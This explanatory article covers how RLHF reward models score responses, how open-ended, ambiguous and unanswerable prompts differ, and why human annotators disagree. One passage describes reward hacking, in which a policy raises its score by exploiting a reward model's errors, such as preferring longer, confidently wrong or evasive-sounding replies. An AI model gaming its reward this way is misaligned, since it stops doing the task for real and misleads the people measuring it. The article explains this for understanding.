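# How reward models score answers to open-ended, ambiguous and unanswerable prompts

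## How a reward model turns human comparisons into scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to estimate how good people would find the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The program learns to give the preferred response the higher score. These scores then guide the training of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model being trained the policy.

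*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where contractors compared video clips a second or two long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. The study's annotators preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

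The procedure is easiest to follow when one response is plainly better, but for many prompts none is. Suppose a language model gives three replies to Machiavelli's question, "Is it better to be feared or loved?" The first gives a verdict, that it is better to be feared if you cannot be both, because people drop an affection once it works against their interests but do not lose a fear of punishment so easily. The second makes the answer conditional, since a manager whose staff can quit is better off being loved while an officer in a rout may need to be feared, and it ends with a question about which position the user is in. The third is that great leaders rise above the choice and balance strength with compassion, which reads well, but nobody could act on it or check it. A reward model will give each reply a number, but it is much harder to establish whether the numbers can distinguish a reply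 that settles the user's question from one that gives part of an answer or only sounds like one.

### From one comparison to a score

Suppose an annotator, usually a paid contractor, compares two of the replies to the Machiavelli prompt, the verdict and the one about balance, and picks the verdict. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row doesn't include the annotator's reason, if there was one, or the strength of the preference. Some interfaces do record strength, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that nearly everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

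Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by having about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers told them to infer what the user meant and to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear, so some of the most ambiguous prompts never reached the reward model.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with an altered ending. Where the original network would predict the next word, a new final layer puts out a single number. Training runs this network on both responses and compares the two scores with the annotator's choice, using a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

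P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores 1 point higher and to 95 percent if A scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

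Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each row it reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model scores the verdict 2 and the reply about balance 1, and the annotator chooses the verdict. The scores gave that choice a probability of 73 percent, so the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other reply, the loss would have been 1.31. The update raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. That is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 for the opposite choice, so the scores move more when the choice was less expected. Over many annotators, the updates balance when the predicted share matches the real share. If 73 people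 in 100 choose the verdict, the best-fitting gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences.

Score gaps vary widely in practice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same set of dialogues and averaged their score gaps for each pair of responses. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored 9.16 higher than a reply that supplied one, which the formula converts to a near-certain preference for the refusal. When a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, both responses were clarifying questions, and the gap was 0.0027. In about a quarter of the pairs, the response that the annotator had rejected scored higher on average. Some of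 those labels are probably mistakes, but annotators also disagree for legitimate reasons.

### Scores have no fixed zero

The formula contains r(A) and r(B) only as a difference. Adding 100 to the score of every response to the Machiavelli prompt would leave the predicted probabilities, the loss and the ranking unchanged. Comparison training therefore does not fix the overall level of the scores for any one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a level themselves, so before reinforcement learning they shifted the scores to make responses written by their contractors average zero.

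If a reply about fear and love scores 4 and a reply about tax law scores 2, the scores are therefore not evidence that the first user got the better answer. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on learning the strength of preferences, makes the same point with poems and code. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

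In practice, reward model scores are somewhat more comparable across prompts than the training loss guarantees. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They did this with each of six open reward models, and the responses they kept had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separate responses. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the quality of the selection for all six models. Three of the models had been trained on absolute ratings, which contain information about overall quality, but the three trained on comparisons lost at least as much, between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Presumably, because the same network scores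 every prompt, it learns some general measure of quality that applies across prompts. The loss does not enforce this, however, and no particular score means that a response has answered the question.

### A tie, a split and "it depends"

An annotator may well think that the choice between the verdict and the conditional reply depends on who is asking. A form with two buttons can't record that, so the annotator picks one. If half of all annotators pick each reply, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, as they would be for two word-for-word identical replies.

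Letting people decline to pick a winner helps only to a limited extent. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which made it indistinguishable from an even split, and they dropped the incomparable pairs from the data. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies two of these extensions, from 1967 and 1970, to language-model training. In both, a tie becomes more likely as the gap between the scores shrinks. A tie therefore still means "about equally good", and neither extension can represent a preference that would flip with the user's circumstances.

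Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that when each anonymous annotator chooses once between two options, it is impossible to tell why they disagree, however much data is collected. An even split could mean that every annotator chose at random, that half would always choose A and the other half always B, or that everyone would have declined to choose if the form had let them. The first case calls for averaging out the noise, the second for adapting the response to the person, and the third for asking a question first. Asking the same people twice reveals a lasting division, since people with a settled view repeat it and people choosing at random often do not. An option to abstain reveals who would rather not choose, and distinguishing all three cases requires both methods. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, but the result is a proof about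 what the labels contain, so a larger reward model would not overcome this limit.

An even split among annotators calls for equal scores, but reward models may not give them in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models leave a similar gap between the scores of two answers whether or not annotators disagree about which is better.

### What developers do with the scores

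The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and only the order of the scores matters.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on 31,000 prompts, and they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. In its usual form the quantity that the policy learns to maximise is

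r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y on prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that is ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Wang and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers and holds it near the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate. Because the score is now weighed against a penalty, the size of the gap between two responses' scores matters as well as its sign, even when the responses are equally good.

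*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, adds data filtering to the list of uses. Filtering compares scores across different prompts, so the lack of a fixed zero point becomes a practical problem.

### Other scorers, and why preferences remain

The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning it outputs only a number. Generative reward models write a judgment in words before they give a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains one to fill in a structured form, criterion by criterion, and rewards it for matching the median mark of several leading language models. The training checks only the marks, not the free-form reasoning, so a sensible-looking explanation doesn't prove that the mark followed from it.

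An LLM judge requires no such training. Someone prompts a general-purpose language model to compare or grade responses and uses its output as the judgment. In 2025, Malik and colleagues ranked trained reward models and LLM judges together. The highest-scoring trained reward model averaged 84.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5, but Gemini scored 12 points higher on mathematics.

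Some tasks don't require human comparisons or a reward model. A short program can check a mathematical result against the known answer or run code against its tests, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and his example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Open-ended requests are common. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18 percent. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves or define in a formula, and comparisons make use of that ability. However, this means that reward models are often used on prompts where nobody can look up whether the score was right.

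This leaves room for reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving in the way the score was supposed to measure. A reward model imperfectly copies human judgments that were themselves imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, mentions annotators who favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong, and *C2*, a 2026 paper on reward modelling, describes scalar reward models as sensitive to superficial features. Such errors might do little harm across a fixed set of responses, but optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N does this on a small scale and reinforcement learning on a large one. The drift penalty limits how far the search can go, and Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons during training so that people could mark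 down exploits as they appeared. An answer key would reveal the problem in mathematics, but there is none for the question about fear and love. If annotators even slightly preferred the sentence about balance, the policy can learn to raise its score by writing more sentences like it.

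## Kinds of prompt that have no single answer, and kinds of response to them

The question about fear and love has no answer key because informed people weigh the two differently. A request for a poem has none because many poems would do, and a question about an unsolved problem has none because nobody has found the answer. A good reply looks different in each case, so judging whether a reward model scored a reply well requires knowing which kind of prompt the reply answered.

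### Four kinds of prompt

A many-answer prompt is one that several different responses satisfy equally well. One example is "Write a metaphor involving time", from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real chatbot requests that Jiang, Chai and colleagues introduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). A response could compare time to a river or a landlord, and neither is the one correct answer. The boundary of the category is less clear. Jiang and colleagues class a request for an email arranging a catch-up with a business contact as open-ended, but a request for an email thanking someone called Kathy for her fast reply and acknowledging her invoice as closed-ended. Many different emails would satisfy either user, but the user writing to Kathy has already specified the content, so only the wording can vary.

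An ambiguous prompt has more than one reasonable reading, and the right answer depends on which one the user meant. "What is the population of Cambridge?" has one answer for the English city and another for the city in Massachusetts. "What is the legal drinking age?" is a borderline case, because it could be ambiguous between countries or lack a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models decline to answer when they should. It separates questions with an unclear intent from questions whose context lacks a required detail, though the paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. A workable rule is to call a prompt ambiguous if someone could list its likely readings and answer each one. By that rule, the drinking-age question is ambiguous if the user is probably in one of two countries, and lacks information if the user could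 be anywhere.

The answer to a contested prompt depends on values or tastes that differ among informed people. Two people could agree on every fact about deterrence and wrongful convictions and still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers. The stakes can also be trivial, as when an Infinity-Chat user asks whether to buy new Zara sneakers or used Adidas ones. Another user asks for strong arguments for why some people allow the death penalty. Jiang and colleagues label this request value-laden, but it is only marginally contested, because an opponent of the death penalty could write a good answer and readers on both sides could agree that it was good.

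An unanswerable prompt is one that no response can correctly answer as asked, sometimes because nobody knows the answer. Infinity-Chat includes "Is there life on other planets?" among questions that invite diverse responses, but "yes" and "no" are not equally good answers, because one of them is false. Forecasts are harder to classify. Nobody knows how AI will change human relationships over the next 50 years, but a person can reason about it well or badly, and a user who asks probably expects some speculation.

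Other questions rest on a false premise. Nobody can correctly explain why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, because he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. But an Infinity-Chat user who asks for an 800-word essay on why 6 is afraid of 7 knows that numbers have no feelings and wants the joke. The question "Why is equal pay for equal work not worth imposing on an economy?" is also borderline, because its premise is a disputed value judgment rather than a plain error.

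A question can also be sound but leave out information needed to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They made more such questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Removing context does not always make a question unanswerable, though. They dropped one existing set of web searches, some labelled unanswerable, after finding that they could answer many of the questions without the accompanying text.

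The last group consists of paradoxes and ill-formed questions. "This sentence is false" can't consistently be called true or false, because each label implies the other. "What is zero to the power of zero?" is a borderline case. Many mathematicians define the value as 1 and others leave it undefined, so whether the question is ill-formed depends on the convention.

A prompt can belong to more than one of these kinds. "What is the best investment if I invest 60,000 euros?" leaves out when the user will need the money and depends on future returns that nobody knows. Even if the user supplied every personal detail, it would still have several equally sensible answers. The question about fear and love is both contested and ambiguous, since "better" could mean better for the ruler or better for the ruled. If the user is a student who wants to know what Machiavelli thought, the question isn't contested,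 and the verdict is the right answer.

### How existing datasets divide the ground

Jiang and colleagues began with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to sort the requests. It marked 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, then gave each open-ended request one or more category labels.

| Group in Infinity-Chat | Categories, with share of open-ended requests |
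|---|---|
| Creative content | Creative content generation 58.0% |
| Brainstorming | Brainstorming and ideation 15.2% |
| Open-ended questions | Analytical and interpretive 22.6%; speculative and hypothetical 22.2%; abstract conceptual 10.0%; philosophical 3.5%; ambiguous everyday 2.6% |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial 2.5%; value-laden 2.3% |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%; communication styles 3.2% |
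| Information-seeking | Concept explanations 23.6%; skill development 23.5%; problem solving 19.3%; recommendations 11.0%; personal advice 4.1%; decision support 2.2% |

The shares add up to 264 percent, so the average request has between two and three labels. Most of these requests are many-answer prompts, and relatively few depend on values. The low figure for ambiguity is not a reliable estimate of how often people write ambiguous prompts, because GPT-4o reworded unclear requests while sorting them. The category labels are also approximate, since human annotators agreed with them 74.7 percent of the time. In a separate check, a majority of three annotators judged 89 of 100 requests to be open-ended, but they often differed about how open-ended a request was. For one request, one annotator saw fewer than three reasonable answers and the other two saw more than 20.

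Some requests in the collection have many possible replies but no correct one. A user who asks for a strategy to double 1,000 euros in a month can get many suggestions, but none will reliably work. A prompt can therefore be both open-ended in Jiang and colleagues' sense and unanswerable.

CoCoNot, a 2024 benchmark by Faeze Brahman and colleagues, groups requests by why a language model might not comply with them. Kirichenko and colleagues list its subsets as false presumptions, underspecification, incomprehensible requests, subjective questions, unknowns, temporal limits, unsupported requests, humanizing requests and safety. Several of these match the divisions above, but others concern the system more than the question. For instance, an unsupported request is for something the system cannot do, and a humanizing request treats the system as a person. Safety differs from both groups because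 a dangerous question can have a clear answer.

AbstentionBench leaves out CoCoNot's safety subset for that reason. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and groups them into six scenarios:

- Answer unknown: nobody has a documented, commonly agreed answer, and more detail would not help.
- False premise: the question rests on an incorrect statement.
- Stale: the question concerns events after the model's training, so the answer it learned may be out of date.
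- Subjective: the correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- Underspecified context: the surrounding information lacks a detail that would make the question answerable.
- Underspecified intent: the question itself leaves unclear what the user wants.

Infinity-Chat and AbstentionBench imply different standards for contested prompts. Jiang and colleagues treat a question about values as having many valid answers, which would include a reasoned verdict. Kirichenko and colleagues treat abstention as the desirable response to a subjective question, so they would count the same verdict as a failure. However, they define abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, so a reply that explained two positions without choosing between them could meet both standards.

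### When an unknown answer becomes known

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a standard example of a question nobody could answer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. The reply "No proof is known" was therefore correct on 19 November but incorrect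 by 21 November.

The same reply remained correct for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞 listed it as unsolved in November 2026, in *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？*. The site also still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because it used the labels of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for each problem. Clay considers an award only after publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance, so anyone who used its list as an answer key that week would have marked a correct reply about the Riemann hypothesis wrong.

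Closely related questions can also become answerable at different times. In the days after the release, "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" had a definite answer, but mathematicians still had to work out a good answer to "Why is it true?" The Hindustan Times reported in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) that Alpöge acknowledged he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out.

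The natural remedy is to date every claim that something is unknown, but this takes constant work. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking dated 6 October, has separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a question set about current affairs. If an answer had changed between the two, they marked the question as one on which models should abstain, because all the models they tested had finished training before the change. A newer model could have been trained on the later answer, which would make the label wrong for that model.

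Preference data can go out of date in the same way. Suppose that in 2025 an annotator correctly preferred "nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" to "yes, it has been proved", and that someone then proved it in 2026. A row containing only the prompt and the two responses doesn't show when the preference stopped being correct, so a reward model trained on it in 2027 would learn to favour the reply that is now false.

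### Seven kinds of response

A response resolves a prompt if it gives the user what the prompt called for, or correctly shows why that cannot be given. It offers partial insight if it includes true and relevant content that narrows the question without settling it. For the dog owner's question, an accurate list of prednisone's side effects does neither, because it leaves the dose as uncertain as before. Saying that a heavier dog needs a larger dose offers partial insight. Saying that the prescribed dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms resolves the prompt, because the owner can then weigh the dog and calculate the dose.

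Besides offering partial insight, a system can give one answer, give several answers for different readings of the prompt, or ask a clarifying question. It can also hedge by stating doubt about a specific claim, or abstain and explain why. Finally, it can evade the question, which leaves the user no better informed about it. An evasive reply, like the one about balancing strength with compassion, may be fluent and contain nothing false.

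None of these forms of response resolves a question by itself. "Nobody knows" resolves a question about P versus NP if it comes with a correct account of what is missing, but it fails as an answer to a question about the capital of Australia. AbstentionBench uses a less demanding measure, in which an LLM judge marks each response only as an abstention or not. A careful explanation of why a question has no answer could therefore receive the same mark as a string of caveats. The judge agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a checked sample.

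### Which responses resolve which prompts

For a prompt with many good answers, one is usually enough. A user who wants a metaphor about time doesn't need to be told that other metaphors exist, and answering a question about which style they prefer usually takes more effort than reading a first attempt. Some users, especially when brainstorming, would rather have three short options than one finished piece. Different good answers should score equally.

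With an ambiguous prompt the best choice depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the intended one, w the cost to the user of an answer to the wrong reading, and c the cost of having to reply to a question. Answering the likeliest reading is better than asking when

(1 − p) · w < c

If giving a wrong answer is five times as bad as asking a question, the system should answer when it is 90 percent sure what the user means, since 0.1 × 5 is less than 1, and ask when it is 70 percent sure, since 0.3 × 5 is more than 1. Giving both answers is often better still. In the Cambridge example, that takes one extra clause. But if the user requests a long essay on the history of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state, covering both would mean writing two essays, so asking first makes more sense.

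People will disagree most about how to rank responses to contested prompts. A reply that explains which values or circumstances favour each side lets users with different values reach their own conclusions, which is a good reason to rank it first. A verdict with reasons is still useful, because the user can examine and reject the reasons. Someone asking about sneakers probably wants only a verdict. On the death penalty, many people would object to a chatbot that pressed its own view on millions of users, while others would find a refusal to take sides evasive. "It's a matter of opinion" belongs near the bottom on either view, because anyone who asks presumably knows that already.

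A good reply to an unanswerable prompt explains why it can't be answered and gives whatever help is still possible. Asked whether P equals NP, it would explain that the problem is open and that most specialists think the answer is no. If a question names the wrong work as the reason for Einstein's Nobel Prize, a good reply would correct the mistake and name the right work. Confidently making up an answer is usually worse than evading the question, because the user may act on it. A made-up drug dose for a dog, for example, could harm the animal. The counterargument is that people can check a specific claim and catch the error, which they can't do with a vague reply.

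| Prompt | What resolves it | A defensible ranking, best first | Where reasonable people differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-answer | Any good answer | One good answer or several, tied > clarifying question > evasion | Several options may be better than one |
| Ambiguous | Answers to each likely reading, or one answer to the intended reading | Several answers by reading > clarifying question > one answer with its reading stated > one answer with no reading stated > evasion | Ask first if answers are long or errors costly; answer first if one reading is very likely |
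| Contested | An account of what the choice depends on, or a reasoned verdict if the user wanted one | Answers by value or circumstance > reasoned verdict > partial insight > evasion | A verdict may come first on matters of taste |
| Answer not known | Abstention with correct, current reasons | Abstention with reasons and partial insight > abstention with reasons alone > hedged guess > evasion > confident answer | A hedged estimate may come first for forecasts |
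| False premise | Correction of the premise | Correction plus an answer to the nearest sound question > correction alone > evasion > answer that accepts the premise | Playing along is right for jokes and fiction |
| Missing information | A usable rule, or a question that names the missing fact | Rule plus clarifying question > clarifying question alone > partial insight > evasion > answer with an invented fact | A question alone may be safer if the user could misapply the rule |
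| Paradox or ill-formed | Explanation of the defect | Explanation plus a repaired question > explanation alone > evasion > answer that ignores the defect | For gibberish, a clarifying question comes first |

A clarifying question is hard to classify because it doesn't answer the prompt by itself. It counts as resolving in the missing-information row because it correctly identifies why an answer isn't yet possible, but for the Cambridge prompt it only delays an answer the system could have given immediately.

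When a prompt belongs to several kinds, a reply may need to combine several kinds of response. For the user with 60,000 euros, it could explain that nobody knows which investment will do best, suggest a savings account for money needed within two years and a broad share fund for money that can stay invested for 20, and ask which applies. This is a strong answer by the table's standards, but an annotator who wanted a direct recommendation might still prefer a reply that named one fund.

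## What people are asked, and why they disagree

Suppose two annotators compare replies to the user with 60,000 euros. One prefers the reply that asks when the user will need the money, and the other prefers the one that names a fund. One annotator may have misread something, they may have pictured different users, or they may want different things from a chatbot. A developer who trains on their choices has to make some assumption about why they disagreed.

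### The assumption that disagreement is error

Most training methods assume that one response in each pair is truly better and that annotators sometimes choose the wrong one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three assumptions: people have a preference between the responses, the task captures it, and combining many answers recovers the truth when people disagree.

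*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the basic Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as sharing the same underlying preferences. Some researchers relax this by letting annotators differ in reliability. If k stands for an annotator's reliability, the chance that they prefer A becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · (r(A) − r(B))))

When A scores 1 point higher than B, an annotator with reliability k = 3 picks A 95 percent of the time, one with k = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and one with k = 0 picks it 50 percent of the time. Less reliable annotators pick the worse response more often, but all annotators have the same view of which response is worse.

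This view is still used for open-ended tasks. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and then infers a "latent ground truth" label for each pair. The paper lists cultural background, along with attention and capability, as a reason reliability varies. The method could therefore rate an annotator as unreliable for consistently preferring a style that the other annotators rarely prefer.

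If error were the whole explanation, people would disagree mainly about responses of similar quality, and strong preferences in opposite directions would be rare.

### What annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets made up mostly of real user requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

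A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight or tied. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. The public release of HelpSteer2 contains less disagreement because its creators removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Such opposite preferences would be rare if annotators shared the same ranking and made only small errors in applying it.

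To find out what lay behind the disagreements, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes.

| Cause | Example of what annotators saw | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
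| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of regional hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or describing physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
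| One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160 percent because a pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes. Counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but verbosity would still be a more common cause than errors unless many labels changed.

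Errors account for 14 and 24 percent of the disagreements, and even some of these may be reasonable. The category covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may overlook and another may notice but consider minor. These figures don't set an upper limit on annotator error, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the responses. A careless click on a long reply looks the same as a preference for long replies, and telling them apart requires asking the annotators again.

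### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, tested on a small scale how consistent people's preferences are. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before 68 percent of the time.

Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if people pick their usual favourite 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two different people with identical tastes and the same unsteadiness would also agree 68 percent of the time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), cite agreement of about 65 percent between annotators in earlier datasets. Results from ten people doing a different task can't explain that figure, but the arithmetic shows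 that low agreement alone doesn't prove that people want different things.

People may also give inconsistent answers because they have no settled preference, rather than because they misreport one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which one person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57 percent of these cases as "non-attitudes". One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

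They classified another 32 percent as constructed preferences, where the content gives people something to weigh but they weigh it differently each time. One annotator scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could look balanced one time and evasive the other. One person could give both scores to the reply about balancing strength with compassion for the same reason.

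These percentages cover only ratings that had already changed, and the classification depends heavily on content. All the inconsistent ratings of generic messages counted as non-attitudes, although a distracted annotator would produce them too. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also found that it can shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the 13-point difference may arise because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

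Retesting also fails to detect when people consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still repeat their own answers exactly when retested.

### Whether experts agree more

Experts also disagree, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the only reason annotators do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They used a detailed rubric with eight criteria and practised together for 90 minutes first, but only about 27 percent of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies.

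The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply made its limits clear. One gave 92 percent of replies a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, and explained in an interview that a reply needed to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96 percent of the replies that this colleague gave a 4.

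Some of this disagreement would disappear in a comparison task. Two people can rank replies identically even if one always scores them a point lower, and someone who gives nearly everything a 2 has almost no preference to record. But the psychiatrists also seem to have understood the criteria differently, since the correlation between scores for empathy and for clear limits was 0.90 for one and 0.40 for another. If a tighter rubric required replies to remind users that they are talking to an AI, the scores would probably converge. Someone would still have to decide whether good replies need that reminder, which the psychiatrists disagreed about.

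Experts also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same. The rest all moved by one point, so the judgments were roughly stable. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5 percent, so the sample may have been very small.

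### How the form of the question changes the data

Suppose 100 people compare two good metaphors about time. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty see no real difference. The score gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns from their answers depends on whether the rating form lets those sixty mark a tie or makes them choose.

| What happens to the 60 undecided people | Share recorded for A | Best-fitting score gap |
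|---|---|---|
| They declare a tie and the developer drops those answers | 75% | 1.10 |
| They have to choose and pick at random | 60% | 0.41 |
| They have to choose and all pick A because it is longer | 90% | 2.20 |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that, in general, a reward model learns the wrong strength of preference if people find two answers equally good but can't record a tie. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, annotation guidelines usually rule ties out, which has probably made the data fit the Bradley–Terry model better than people's real preferences would. The last row of the table is the most worrying for prompts with many good answers, because a feature that few people care about can decide most of the votes.

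Some forms let people mark a weak preference instead. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing training methods, told annotators to call one response slightly better when a pair differed only in punctuation. About 18 percent of the preferences it collected were slight, but it converted them to ordinary wins for training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on "much better" judgments, because people were less consistent when they had called a response only slightly better. That gives cleaner data, but it removes the close calls, which are probably common when several answers are good.

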